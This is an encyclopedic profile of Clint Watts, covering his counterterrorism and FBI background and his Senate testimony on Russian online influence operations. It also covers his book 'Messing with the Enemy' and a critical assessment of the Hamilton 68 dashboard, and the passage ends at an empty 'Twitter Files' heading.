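# Clint Watts of the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center: career, public writing and views on AI disinformation

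## Who is Clint Watts, and how did they come to lead Microsoft's work on influence operations?

Clint Watts is an American analyst of propaganda and covert political influence online. A former US Army infantry officer and FBI special agent, Watts first studied how jihadist groups recruit. Watts came across pro-Russian accounts on Twitter in 2014 and became widely known in 2017 by testifying about them to the US Senate. In 2022 Microsoft bought Watts's consultancy, Miburo, and made Watts head of the team that is now the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks attempts by Russia, Iran and China to sway people in other countries.

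An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to shape what a foreign public believes, discusses or does. "Active measures" is the older Soviet and Russian term for covert political influence using methods such as forgery, front groups and planted stories. In GZERO Media's *Foreign Influence, Cyberspace, and Geopolitics* (2023), a podcast episode produced in partnership with Microsoft, Watts summed up the idea as winning through "the force of politics rather than the politics of force". A state that cannot defeat the United States militarily may still advance its aims by influencing American politics.

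Trolls and bots do much of this work on social media. A troll is a person who posts to provoke or deceive, in this context often under a false identity and for pay. A bot is an account run by software. Bots are useful mainly for repetition, because a few hundred of them can make a small conversation look like a large one. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, and a deepfake is synthetic audio or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The same podcast episode opened with a deepfake in which Hillary Clinton appeared to praise Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida. It was convincing enough that Reuters investigated it and showed it to be false.

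### Army, FBI and West Point

Watts graduated from the US Military Academy at West Point in 1995 and became an infantry officer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Watts joined the FBI as a special agent and served on a Joint Terrorism Task Force, a unit in which the bureau works alongside other agencies. Watts earned a master's degree from the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in 2005, and by the middle of that decade was executive officer of the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at West Point. Watts then consulted for the FBI's Counterterrorism Division and National Security Branch and did analysis for US Special Operations Command.

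The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Clint Watts*, a biography for the 2017 hearing, and the Milken Institute's *Clint Watts*, from his first years at Microsoft, give nearly the same list of posts in nearly the same words. Neither gives dates for his FBI service. The Milken Institute warns that speakers write their own biographies and that it does not verify them, so agreement between such profiles should not count as independent confirmation. Still, the core of the list was in print by 2012, well before Watts had a public reputation to protect.

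The FBI years matter less to Watts's later work than the job title suggests. In an interview recorded in August 2018 for the PBS documentary series *Frontline*, Watts said that the FBI work involved programmes, training and intelligence reform, but not social media. Watts's interest in online recruitment came from West Point and from research projects that Special Operations Command sometimes paid for.

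Watts's longest affiliation outside government was with the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a think tank in Philadelphia. The formal fellowship dates from June 2012, when FPRI (2012) announced Watts's appointment as a senior fellow. Watts was then also a senior analyst at the Navanti Group, a research company. Some accounts date the affiliation to 2011. When FPRI (2018) named Watts a Distinguished Research Fellow, it credited them with ten years of contributions, which would mean a start in about 2008. "Ten years" may be a round number, or it may include informal work before the appointment. The 2012 announcement lists four of Watts's publications, all from 2007 and 2008, and FPRI published none of them. A second title, Robert A. Fox Fellow, was still new in July 2015, when FPRI (2015) used it to introduce an article by Watts on countering the propaganda of the Islamic State (ISIS).

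Watts was a regular guest on MSNBC's *Morning Joe* by September 2016 and became an NBC analyst after testifying to the Senate in March 2017.

### From foreign fighters to Russian accounts

Watts's early work was on foreign fighters, people who travel abroad to join someone else's war. Watts's publications from 2007 and 2008 include a co-edited Combating Terrorism Center study of al Qaeda in the Horn of Africa and two articles on where foreign fighters came from and how recruiters reached them. Social media proved a good way to study them. Al Qaeda in Iraq posted prolifically on YouTube, and Watts told Frontline that researchers at the centre watched the videos and tried to work out who the insurgents were and where they operated. Later the researchers could follow recruits towards Somalia, Syria and Iraq, and see what material had interested them and which route they took. Watts estimated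 that about a dozen people were doing such work at the time.

Watts and John E. Brennan (not the John O. Brennan who later ran the CIA) wrote *Capturing the Potential of Outlier Ideas in the Intelligence Community* for the December 2011 issue of the CIA's journal. The essay shows how Watts thought about evidence. They started from a claim by Richards Heuer, a writer on the psychology of intelligence analysis, that agencies usually fail because analysts discount information that does not fit what they already believe, and less often because nobody collected it. Watts and Brennan called the discounted information "outliers" and asked how an agency might look for it on purpose.

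Their evidence was a set of online surveys. On 2 January 2011 Watts asked what would change in counterterrorism if Osama bin Laden died. A little over 30 members of the public and 30 people with professional expertise answered, and both groups chose "no change" at high rates. The few who answered otherwise often explained why in the comments, and the authors found those comments the most useful part. On 27 April Watts opened a longer survey through a personal blog, SelectedWisdom.com, and 325 people responded. US forces killed bin Laden five days later, and Watts ran a third poll that morning.

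The results support the argument only in part. Asked who could lead al Qaeda next, most people picked Ayman al-Zawahiri, the well-known deputy. Only five of 130 picked Sayf al-Adel, whom early reports then identified as interim leader. But al-Zawahiri did get the job, as Watts and Brennan acknowledged. They also conceded that 30 people are not a crowd. A historical example supports the argument better. In 1952 translators and analysts working for the CIA noticed that Chinese propaganda left out the word "Stalinism", though Soviet and Chinese texts otherwise shared a creed. They took it as an early sign of a split between the two countries. Their colleagues, sure that communism was a single bloc, did not believe them until Soviet and Chinese troops fought in 1969. Watts's team at Microsoft would later do similar work, reading propaganda closely for oddities.

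Watts told Frontline that in early 2014, Twitter accounts began attacking an article Watts had written about whether the United States could deal with Ahrar al-Sham, an Islamist rebel group in Syria. The extremists Watts was used to would argue for a while and move on, but these accounts kept at it. They shared the same links at about the same time, claimed to be scattered across Europe, the United States and Australia, and always took a pro-Russian position, on Ukraine as well as on Syria. Some overlapped with followers of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that favoured the Assad government. That spring, many of the accounts pushed a petition on the White House website to give Alaska back to Russia. Watts studied the pattern with two other researchers of online extremism, Andrew Weisburd and J.M. Berger.

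Watts was interested in how the Russian effort tried to change what people thought while they stayed where they were, whereas ISIS wanted them to come and join it. In 2015, Watts recalled, the same accounts moved on from Syria and Ukraine to divisive American subjects, including race and policing. They also took up a rumour that Jade Helm, a military exercise in the US Southwest, was cover for martial law. Watts said it was unclear whether Americans or Russians started the rumour, and that the link to the coming presidential election was not apparent until the last months of the year.

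This is a recollection from 2018, when the outcome was already known. Published evidence from the time is thinner but consistent with it. Watts dated their first published remark on fake American accounts to a paragraph in an FPRI article about Syria from September 2015. Fuller articles followed in 2016 in *The Daily Beast* and *War on the Rocks*. Yet in September 2016, FPRI's *Terrorism at Home and Abroad* still presented Watts as an expert on radicalisation and terrorists' use of social media. Six months later, the biography for the Senate hearing put terrorism forecasting first and mentioned Russia as a more recent interest. So the change of subject took about three years, and Watts approached the new subject with the habits of a counterterrorism researcher and little background in Russian affairs.

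Those habits had a weakness, because matching posts and a consistent pro-Russian line are good evidence that accounts are acting together, or at least that they agree, but don't show who controls them. The same problem recurs throughout the dispute over Hamilton 68, the public dashboard of tweets from accounts said to be linked to Russian influence that Watts and colleagues launched in August 2017.

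### Miburo and the move to Microsoft

Watts founded Miburo Solutions in January 2013, while still working mainly on terrorism. Watts told the Senate in 2017 about consulting work that ranged from training and research for military, intelligence and police organisations to advising banks on cybersecurity intelligence. By the time Microsoft announced its purchase of Miburo on 14 June 2022, the company specialised in detecting and responding to foreign influence operations. Microsoft completed the purchase on 1 July.

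Watts told GZERO Media that the purpose of the merger was to connect what Miburo could see on public websites and social media with what Microsoft could see of hacking. Microsoft could see a good deal of the hacking because attackers target its products and customers.

Watts's team at Microsoft was first called the Digital Threat Analysis Center, and Microsoft's *Defending the information space from cyber-enabled influence operations* (2023) still introduced Watts as its head in May 2023. By early November, Watts was appearing as general manager of the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), so the team was renamed between those dates.

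### How MTAC works

Watts has compared the team to a newspaper. Each analyst has a beat, such as Russian operations in Africa, and follows the conversation there in the local language for long enough to notice when something is unusual. In November 2023 the team had 28 members who together spoke 13 languages. Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today's nation-state threats* (2025) reports at least 16 languages by August of that year. New analysts work in groups of three or four that include someone who knows cybersecurity or data science and someone who knows the region, often a former journalist.

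The first clue tends to be small. With the Russian accounts of 2014, the most useful technical sign was the time of day. People who claimed to be Americans were posting in shifts, at two in the morning US time, mostly about Syria. Analysts then look for firmer evidence. In one investigation, they found more than 30 websites that pushed material from Beijing to local readers in various countries. All of the sites ran from the same three IP addresses, which tied them to shared equipment.

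Watts called tracking hack-and-leak operations a speciality of the team. In these operations, intruders steal private documents and someone publishes them when they will do the most damage. A separate group, the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center (MSTIC), investigates the break-in, while MTAC tracks where the stolen material appears. The two groups share their findings. Watts's rule of thumb is that whoever leaks first is usually working with the hacker.

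MTAC ranks "actors" by impact rather than trying to catch everything. An actor is a set of accounts, websites or blogs that share techniques and infrastructure and aim a consistent message at a particular audience. Microsoft defines impact by how many people see the content, whether the subject and the moment are politically sensitive, and how long the content lasts as people copy and rework it. On that basis, MTAC estimates that about 5 per cent of actors account for 95 per cent of the impact. Microsoft gives no calculation for the figure, so it is best taken as an experienced team's impression. Many of the persistent actors are private companies, which governments hire because selling a message online takes marketing skills that officials seldom have.

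This way of working is in some tension with the 2011 essay. MTAC's analysts look first for culprits they already know, reasoning that successful operators stick with what works. During the 2024 US election they could often name the party responsible within minutes. This is efficient and probably right most of the time, but it is also the situation Watts and Brennan warned about, in which a familiar explanation comes to mind so easily that nobody examines the odd case. The safeguard is evidence from shared servers and records of intrusions, but this comes largely from signals that only Microsoft can see, so outsiders can seldom check it.

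Under Watts, Microsoft published MTAC's main findings as posts on its policy blog, with Watts as the named author, and released longer reports alongside them. In one such post, in February 2023, Microsoft attributed the hack of the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* to Iran. Other posts covered Russia's role in African coups, its campaign against the 2024 Paris Olympics, and foreign activity around that year's US election. Watts also spoke publicly for the team. He told Breaking Defense, for example, that generative AI had so far disappointed the propagandists who tried it. MTAC now lists the malicious use of AI as one of its two areas of work, along with tracking states.

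### Watts's present position

Watts's think-tank posts appear to be over. FPRI's *Clint Watts* describes the fellowship there in the past tense, and the German Marshall Fund's *Clint Watts* calls Watts a former fellow.

Watts's current position at Microsoft is less clear. His author page on Microsoft's blog, *Clint Watts*, lists him as general manager of MTAC, but its newest post is dated 23 October 2024. The Council of Europe's undated page, also called *Clint Watts*, gives the same job title in the present tense. Neither Microsoft's August 2025 article about MTAC nor MTAC's own web page names the centre's head.

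Watts was general manager of MTAC in October 2024, but whether they still held the post in December 2026 is not publicly documented. Posts under Watts's name appeared about every two months until October 2024, when a report on the US election was followed by a long gap. The gap might suggest that Watts left, but that report is also the newest on MTAC's page, so Microsoft may simply have changed how it publishes the team's work.

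## What did Watts tell the Senate in 2017, and what does Messing with the Enemy argue?

Watts's 2017 Senate testimony drew on three years of watching Twitter with Andrew Weisburd and J.M. Berger. The three published their findings in *Trolling for Trump* on 6 November 2016, two days before the presidential election. They argued that Russia was helping Donald Trump's campaign, though not necessarily to make him president. They thought Moscow mainly wanted a bitterly divided electorate and a winner without a clear mandate, and that it could get both even if Trump lost.

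### Following 7,000 accounts

The authors started with the pro-Assad trolls of 2014 and looked at connected accounts. They found dozens that posed as attractive young women eager to talk politics with Americans, some of whom worked in national security. They also found other networks tied to Iran and Russia. By the 2016 election, they had monitored more than 7,000 accounts over 30 months and had sometimes engaged with them directly.

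They sorted the activity into three roles. "Hecklers" worked together to harass a chosen target, "honeypots" befriended people to win their trust, and "hackers" stole private material, sometimes after a honeypot had persuaded the target to click on a link. They found that bots supplied the volume of posts, and that thousands of Russian-language bots had tweeted links to the Alaska petition for weeks before any journalist noticed it.

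Working outwards from known suspects is a good way to map a network, but it doesn't reliably show the network's size. Weisburd and colleagues published neither a list of the accounts nor a rule for including them, so 7,000 is the number they watched and can't be taken as a count of Russian accounts. They said that a mix of Russian-controlled accounts, "useful idiots" and innocent bystanders spread the material, but gave no proportions. In one case Russian operators had adopted a site that its creator described as parody.

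The case for Russian direction rested mostly on how closely the accounts' activity matched that of RT and Sputnik, the Russian state's English-language news outlets. Google had also warned at least one author that government-backed attackers were trying to steal a password. That suggests some government was interested in the research, but it is weak evidence about who ran any particular account.

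In *Disinformation*, the written statement for the Senate hearing, Watts (2017) recalled that the FBI visited the Foreign Policy Research Institute in November 2015 to report a cyber attack aimed at Watts. A few weeks earlier, Watts had published a post there about pro-Russian accounts made to look Western. Some reports present a hack of Watts as a response to "Trolling for Trump", but that article appeared a year after the FBI's visit. The FBI did not name the attacker, and the statement leaves open whether the attack succeeded.

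Watts made stronger claims after the election. *Trolling for Trump* had suggested that such operations "could tip the balance" of a close contest. Five weeks later, Watts and Weisburd wrote in *Politico* that Kremlin operatives "didn't change votes; they won them" (quoted in Political Wire, 2016). The research on the accounts did not measure votes, or even what people thought of the posts they saw.

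### How a false story travelled

Watts testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 30 March 2017, alongside Roy Godson, a scholar of Soviet active measures, and Eugene Rumer, a former US national intelligence officer for Russia. Repeating a list from "Trolling for Trump" almost word for word, Watts said Russia had five aims: to weaken citizens' confidence in democratic government, deepen political divisions, erode trust in officials and institutions, make its own policies popular abroad, and blur the line between fact and fiction. He said its larger goals were to break up the European Union and NATO.

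Watts described the method using Cold War terms for propaganda. "White" outlets, such as RT and Sputnik, are openly state-owned. "Grey" outlets are conspiracy sites and news aggregators whose connection to Russia is unclear or absent. "Black" ones are covert, such as accounts that pose as Americans. A story might start in a white outlet, become more sensational on grey sites and reach ordinary users through black accounts.

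The main example came from the evening of 30 July 2016, when Watts and colleagues saw RT and Sputnik report that terrorists were overrunning the US air base at Incirlik in Turkey. Within minutes, pro-Russian accounts repeated the story, and some added that extremists might seize American nuclear weapons. Watts counted more than 4,000 tweets from the first 78 minutes that linked back to accounts the group already knew. In reality, there was a small protest at the gate and extra security for a visit by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

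Watts told Senator Mark Warner that so many accounts posted at once because a burst of posts can push a subject into a platform's list of trending topics, which journalists watch, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's transcript, *Disinformation* (2017). One of the hashtags on the Incirlik tweets was #Media. Once a news organisation responds, even to check the claim, the story can spread without further help. The most common words in the English-language profiles included "God", "military", "Trump" and "Christian". Watts said that an operator could collect the profiles of real people in Wisconsin, find the most common words in them and build accounts to match.

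The example shows coordinated amplification well, but it is weaker evidence of persuasion because Watts gave no figures for how many Americans saw or believed the story. He also told the committee that the story did not get out of control because somebody refuted it quickly.

### Rubio, Trump and the money trail

Watts said that Russian outlets and trolls had worked against candidates hostile to the Kremlin in both parties' primaries. He told Senator Marco Rubio, a member of the committee, that "you anecdotally suffered from these efforts". In his written statement, he said the Russian campaign "may have helped sink" such candidates.

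Senator James Lankford asked why Vladimir Putin had thought he could get away with using active measures. Watts replied that they had worked partly because Trump had at times used them against opponents. He said that Paul Manafort, then Trump's campaign chairman, had gone on CNN and cited the Incirlik story as a terrorist attack, and that Trump had repeated what appeared to be a false Sputnik story at a rally. Trump had also said the election might be rigged, which Watts called the leading theme of RT and Sputnik before the vote. Watts added that pro-Russian accounts sent Trump conspiracy theories on Twitter when they knew he was online. None of this required an agreement between Trump and Moscow, and Watts didn't allege one. He also warned that Russia would turn on Trump if his policies changed.

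When Senator Ron Wyden asked how to trace the links between Russian oligarchs, organised crime and the state, Watts first said he was "not the foremost Russian expert". He then advised the committee to find out who paid for the English-language conspiracy sites in Eastern Europe, and to "follow the trail of dead Russians". Watts said that more Russians connected with the investigation had died in the previous three months, some of them in Western countries, but he named none of them. He called his suggestion that Russian intelligence funded the websites a guess or hypothesis.

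Watts was often more careful in answering questions than in writing. In the written statement, Watts wrote that Russian influence had "surfaced" in Britain's vote to leave the European Union. When asked about it, Watts said that the Brexit campaign should be examined and that "I can't prove it one way or another". Godson urged more caution, reminding the senators that Americans had fallen into groupthink before, including in 2002 and 2003, and later found their evidence weaker than they had supposed.

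### What Watts wanted done

Watts asked for two government websites to rebut false stories, one run by the State Department for claims about events abroad and one by the Department of Homeland Security for events at home. He said that whenever hackers stole documents, the FBI should work out how an enemy might use them and help the victims prepare. He also wanted the Treasury and Commerce departments to teach companies to recognise smears and fake accounts.

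Watts put more weight on action outside government. He proposed that news organisations agree not to report stolen material that served a Russian campaign, and that social media companies pay for an independent body, "Information Consumer Reports", to rate news outlets for accuracy and orientation. The rating would appear beside each link, like a nutrition label. Watts preferred this to having companies rule on individual stories, which he expected to end in violations of free speech. The news pact is harder to defend, because stolen documents can be both authentic and newsworthy, and an editor who withholds them is also deciding what voters may know. At the end of the hearing, the committee's chairman, Richard Burr, asked whether anyone had taken up the recommendations, and Watts said no.

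On 27 April, Watts testified before the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. In *Cyber-enabled Information Operations*, Watts (2017) tried to distinguish Russian activity from that of profiteers, satirists and ordinary campaigns. He wrote that an effective state does five things, while others do only some of them: it creates material, pushes it through many accounts at once, shares it with chosen audiences, keeps discussing it, and challenges opponents for unusually long periods. The test is useful, but a committed group of volunteers could meet many of its criteria.

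The April statement also described the role of people offline, such as politicians who repeat Russian material unwittingly and sympathisers who promote it by choice. It was much harsher about the United States. Watts said Washington had spent hundreds of millions of dollars since 2001 trying to counter jihadist influence, with little or no progress, and dismissed many of the social media tools it had bought as "modern snake oil". In March Watts had set out tasks for half a dozen agencies, but in April Watts warned that spreading work across government left nobody responsible, and proposed a task force under a single agency. Watts also said that people, "not artificial intelligence", had produced Russia's success, a claim that Watts's later work at Microsoft would test.

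### How the claims held up

Special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report on Russian interference and the Senate Intelligence Committee's five-volume report, published in 2019 and 2020, cover much of the same material.

Mueller's findings support the core of Watts's testimony. Mueller found that the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, had used false American identities to favour Trump and disparage Hillary Clinton, while Russian military intelligence stole and released Democratic documents. The company's American operation began in 2014, when Watts said the build-up took place. In his 2018 indictment of the company, Mueller also stated that its staff had worked to denigrate Rubio, so Watts was right that Rubio was a target. It is still unknown whether this reduced Rubio's support.

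The claim about Trump's use of Russian material also has some support. Mueller found that several campaign officials and two of Trump's sons had cited or retweeted @TEN_GOP, a fake Tennessee Republican account. Watts later told Frontline that the account had more than 100,000 followers. Mueller's investigation did not establish that the campaign had conspired with the Russian government.

Watts missed some things. In the written statement, Watts said social media gave Russia access to Americans "without setting foot in the country", but two of the company's employees had toured the United States in 2014 to gather information. Watts also named the alt-right as a particular target, but the Senate committee found in its second volume that the company targeted no group more than African Americans. This may be because the researchers began their search for accounts with pro-Assad trolls on Twitter,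 while much of the company's work on race took place on Facebook and Instagram. Mueller's report did not tie the deaths of Russians to the interference or show that Russian intelligence paid for the Balkan websites.

Watts most clearly went beyond his evidence when he called the operation "the most effective and efficient influence campaign in world history." He didn't measure its effects or compare it with any other campaign. In their January 2017 assessment, the US intelligence agencies didn't estimate its effect on the election result. The Senate committee found no evidence that anyone had altered votes or voting machines, but that doesn't show whether the propaganda changed anyone's mind.

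Gregory Eady and colleagues tested that in *Nature Communications* in 2023 by matching Americans' survey answers with what had appeared in their Twitter feeds in 2016. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to the company's posts, and the most exposed were strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting, which counts against the idea that Twitter trolls won many votes. The study did not cover Facebook or the stolen emails, which reached a far larger audience through ordinary news coverage, and their effects remain unknown.

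### From Omar Hammami to the reader's own habits

*Messing with the Enemy* (Harper, 2018) places the Russian material in a longer history of people using the internet to manipulate strangers. The opening chapter, excerpted on Perlego, begins in January 2013 with a tweet from Somalia. Watts suspected it came from Omar Hammami, an Alabaman who had joined the jihadist group al-Shabaab and made rap videos for it. Hammami had since fallen out with the group's leader and was on the run, posting videos in which he pleaded for his life.

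Watts had been using Hammami's words against al-Shabaab. He compiled a mocking list of six reasons not to join the group from an autobiography that Hammami had put online. The reasons included a waterborne illness and the likelihood of being murdered by one's own boss. Berger, who was exchanging private messages with Hammami, then told Watts that Hammami read what Watts wrote. Hammami was a fugitive who craved attention, so he could be drawn into conversation, and the more he said in public, the worse al-Shabaab looked to Western recruits. The "messing" in the book's title refers to this tactic.

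Watts then turns to the contest between al Qaeda and the Islamic State. Al Qaeda thought of itself as an elite, formed in training camps and guided by clerics. The Islamic State overtook al Qaeda by using open platforms to let almost anyone take part. Watts is sceptical of official efforts to rebut terrorist messaging. In a passage quoted by Joshua Sinai in The Washington Times (2018), Watts concludes that the most effective answer to terrorist influence "has been to simply kill terrorists", because a group's appeal fades when it loses on the ground.

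The chapters on Russia cover the Syrian trolls, the hecklers and honeypots, and the hacked emails of 2016. Watts is less cautious in them than he was before the Senate, writing that, in his opinion, Russia "absolutely influenced" the election and helped Trump win Michigan and Wisconsin.

Watts then argues that people are so easy to reach because they live in "preference bubbles". According to The Jordan Harbinger Show, he was extending internet activist Eli Pariser's idea of the "filter bubble", in which algorithms decide what a user sees. Algorithms only partly control a preference bubble, since people also build it themselves by following those they agree with and avoiding the rest. In a talk reported by The CyberWire, Watts described two habits that make it worse: "clickbait populism", in which posts that please the crowd win the most attention, and "social media nationalism", which is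 loyalty to an online identity based on shared beliefs. The danger he sees is "social inception", in which a hidden elite steers a crowd into choosing the elite's policies while the crowd believes it is choosing freely.

In the last chapter, Watts advises readers to judge a piece of information by asking whether the source is competent to know, what its motive is, what kind of outlet carries the claim and how the source obtained it. He also revives the proposal for rating news outlets, and suggests that people troll the trolls with pranks and misinformation. That last idea fits poorly with the rest of the book. It may work on one fugitive in Somalia, but on a public platform bystanders will read the misinformation too.

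### Reviews

Most reviewers liked the book. A graduate student writing in American University's *Book Review* found it "hard to fault" and praised its clear explanations, but wanted more on the security of the internet's infrastructure. In *Trolling the Truth*, E. Phil Morgan also praised the book, calling its account of preference bubbles "solid analysis". Morgan had taught Watts, who thanks him in the first chapter as a great professor. Sinai recommended the book as an important reminder to read critically, though he thought it overrated bots and was too partisan about the election, since Clinton had also run a poor campaign.

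The sharpest criticism came in Law & Liberty's *Surviving Russophobia*. The reviewer accepted all of Watts's accusations about what Russia had done but doubted that it had mattered. The reviewer noted that Watts mentions the more than $100,000 Russia spent on Facebook advertisements in 2016, but not that the Trump and Clinton campaigns spent over $80 million. The reviewer also didn't accept the narrow margins in Michigan and Wisconsin as evidence of Russia's effect, because in so close an election "one could describe almost anything as definitive".

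This is a fair objection to the claim about the result, and Watts has no good reply to it. The comparison of advertising budgets is weaker, since most of the Russian company's material was ordinary posts that cost nothing to publish, and the stolen emails were not advertising. Law & Liberty also had doubts about the remedies. It argued that a ratings body would constantly be accused of bias, and that ending anonymous accounts on Twitter, as Watts wanted, would hinder Russian bots but also harm dissidents who organise there against oppressive governments.

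## What did Hamilton 68 measure, and how far does the criticism of it hold?

Watts, Berger and Weisburd had been following pro-Russian accounts for about three years when they turned that work into a public website, Hamilton 68, which launched on 2 August 2017. It was named after the 68th of the *Federalist Papers*, in which Alexander Hamilton wrote about protecting American elections from foreign meddling. The site showed the hashtags, subjects and links that about 600 Twitter accounts were promoting.

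The Washington Times (2017) reported that the fourth builder was Jonathon Morgan, chief executive of the company New Knowledge. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a bipartisan project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, hosted the site and helped fund it. Watts did much of the public explaining, while Berger and Morgan supplied the statistical methods. The journalist Matt Taibbi, later the dashboard's harshest critic, at first called it Watts's "brainchild". Then, in *CTI Files #4* on his own site, Racket News, he credited Morgan with the design and called Watts the frontman, a description that fits the documents better.

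### How an account got on the list

Berger explained how the team selected accounts a few days after the launch, in the German Marshall Fund's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*. The team started from three sets of accounts. One had spread false stories in step with RT and Sputnik, another was openly pro-Russian, and the third seemed to consist of bots that boosted other accounts in Russian influence networks. The team expanded each set into a network of thousands of accounts, far too many to watch, so it scored them.

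"Influence" measured how many reactions an account drew from others in its network, and "exposure" measured how often it reacted to them. The team weighted both by the type of interaction and the number of followers, then added them to get "engagement". Another score, "in-groupness", compared an account's interactions inside the network with those outside it, to find the accounts most like the original set. To find bots, Berger looked for accounts with far more influence than their follower counts would explain, such as one with 5,000 followers that ranked beside accounts with millions.

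All these scores show whom an account talks to and how often, but not who runs it. Berger acknowledged this, writing that the list mixed three kinds of user: accounts that the Russian government probably controlled, "patriotic" pro-Russians with loose ties to the state or none, and people whom the first two groups had influenced and who might not know they were part of anything. He didn't say how many of each there were.

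Berger also estimated that the list was "at least 98 percent accurate", meaning that up to 12 of the 600 accounts might have nothing to do with Russian influence. It did not mean that the other 588 were Russian. The team had developed the scoring in earlier studies of extremists, including supporters of the Islamic State. It works well for that purpose, because someone who talks all day like an Islamic State supporter, to other supporters, probably is one. But an American who shares RT's view of Syria may have reached it independently.

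The team kept the list secret because it did not want to accuse even one person wrongly, and because it expected the accounts to change their behaviour if it named them. In early 2018, the Alliance added in the German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* that it would be unethical to publicly link people to disinformation campaigns if they might not understand their part in them.

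### What a top hashtag could show

The top of the page showed tweets from Russia's official English-language outlets. Charts below them listed the hashtags, topics and links that the 600 accounts had tweeted most in the past 48 hours, and those whose use had grown fastest in percentage terms.

A hypothetical example shows how little a place on those charts could prove. Suppose that Russian operators run 60 of the 600 accounts, and that 300 of the 600 post the same hashtag one afternoon, sending it to the top of the chart. At most 60 of those 300 accounts are Russian-run. Perhaps none are, since the operators may have ignored the hashtag and all 300 could be among the other 540 accounts. The chart would look the same in either case. It also could not show where the hashtag began or how widely the rest of Twitter used it, because the dashboard counted only its own accounts.

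Even the most popular hashtags could appear in a small number of tweets. On 24 September 2017, when players across the National Football League protested during the national anthem, the accounts sent more than 26,000 tweets, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A View from the Digital Trenches*, a report on the dashboard's first year. It was one of their five busiest days of 2017, but the most popular hashtag, #TakeTheKnee, appeared only 106 times.

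### #FireMcMaster

The dashboard produced its first big story within a day of its launch. H.R. McMaster, Donald Trump's national security adviser, had dismissed several officials whom Trump's nationalist supporters liked. On 3 August the hashtag #FireMcMaster spread quickly on Twitter and appeared prominently on the dashboard. The reporter Alexander Panetta tweeted that the new tool showed "today's top messaging priority from the Kremlin". Media Matters' *Russia-linked bots are promoting the ouster of national security adviser McMaster* includes the tweet. *The New York Times* cited the dashboard on 4 August, and the Alliance later counted the citation as an early success.

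Some of the numbers in the coverage were less impressive than they sounded. Business Insider's *'The most well-organized campaign in the history of the alt-right' is targeting McMaster* reported that the accounts' shares of one Breitbart article had risen by 2,300 per cent in 48 hours, but a rise from one share to 24 would produce that figure. The Washington Times wrote that the 600 accounts had tweeted the hashtag more than 50,000 times. That would be over 80 tweets each in less than a week, which is hard to believe when 106 uses were enough to rank a hashtag first on one of the year's busiest days. The figure may have been a count for all of Twitter.

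On 20 August Watts discussed the case on National Public Radio. The presenter told listeners that there was "a Russian hand in the mix" and asked Watts what the evidence was and how certain he could be (WFAE, *Russian Bots Tweeting Calls To Fire McMaster, Former FBI Agent Says*, 2017). Watts described how the team had found the accounts, moving from state outlets to open supporters and then to the bots that amplified them. He didn't say how many of the accounts Russia ran, or that Americans had started the campaign. The same day, Morris (2017) said only that the bots had "helped amplify" the calls, a more cautious claim than the article's headline, *Former FBI Agent Says Russian Twitter Bots Were Behind Push for McMaster Firing*.

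*#FireMcMaster, explained* (2017), an independent study by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, had already traced the campaign. It counted 136,292 tweets with the hashtag between 3 and 6 August. Infowars and Breitbart had published 14 hostile articles about McMaster in five days, and two well-known far-right activists, Jack Posobiec and Paul Joseph Watson, led the campaign on Twitter. Lee Stranahan, who co-hosted a programme on Sputnik, was more effective than either. He used the hashtag 25 times and urged people to call the White House. DFRLab thought that several of the busiest accounts were bots, but did not trace any of them to Russia.

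Russian trolls did attack McMaster, however. Tweets that researchers published in 2018 show that at least 11 accounts run by the Internet Research Agency called for his dismissal on 2 August. One, @TEN_GOP, asked its more than 140,000 followers to retweet the demand. Watts was right that Russian operators had joined in, though the dashboard could not have established it. But joining a campaign that American media and activists had built is very different from being "behind" it.

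### Bots, caveats and the end of the dashboard

The designers stated the limits early. The German Marshall Fund's *Hamilton 68*, the Alliance's launch announcement, said that some of the accounts belonged to people who repeated Russian themes on their own initiative. Berger's methodology statement warned, partly in capitals, against describing the sites the network linked to as Russian propaganda sites.

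But the short descriptions that most people saw were much less careful. The original page headed its main charts "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls". The Foreign Policy Research Institute, Watts's own think tank, announced the launch in *Fox Fellow Clint Watts and Colleagues Launch Hamilton 68*, which promised to show "what Vladimir Putin wants American audiences talking about". Later that month the institute published *Fox Fellow Clint Watts’s Bot-Tracking Website Criticized by Russian-Controlled Sputnik News* (2017). By 7 August, The Soufan Center's *U.S. Politics in the Disinformation Era* (2017) had described the list as "600 Twitter bot accounts".

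*Newsweek* reported that Hamilton 68 had called the campaign against Senator Al Franken "officially a Russian intelligence operation". The Columbia Journalism Review noted that the team denied this. In early 2018, the Alliance clarified that the dashboard "does not 'track bots'" and that a hashtag on it had not necessarily started with the network. It also said that the accounts were not a representative sample of Russian-linked accounts, though in the launch announcement it had said it was aiming for a "representative snapshot" of Russia's English-language operations on Twitter.

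Watts voiced similar frustration to BuzzFeed that February. "I'm not convinced on this bot thing," he said, and called the story about Russian bots overdone. He said some of the accounts belonged to people who were sincerely keen on Russia, and the team did not think Russia commanded all of them. He recalled Senate staff "jumping off a cliff" over something they had seen on the dashboard. Taibbi later took these remarks as Watts questioning his own methodology, but Watts was questioning how much bots achieve and how reporters used the data. He defended the tool as useful to people who studied it for longer than five seconds. His remarks were still a marked change from August, when he had told a national radio audience how the team "pick up on the bots".

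The Alliance retired Hamilton 68 in December 2018. It later said it did so because of its conversations with Twitter, Twitter's release of data on Russian troll accounts, and its own move towards studying openly state-backed media. The successor, Hamilton 2.0, followed only accounts that the Alliance could attribute to the Russian, Chinese or Iranian governments or their media. Even so, according to the Daily Dot, the new page carried a warning not to assume that anyone or anything shown on it was connected to state propaganda.

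### The Twitter Files

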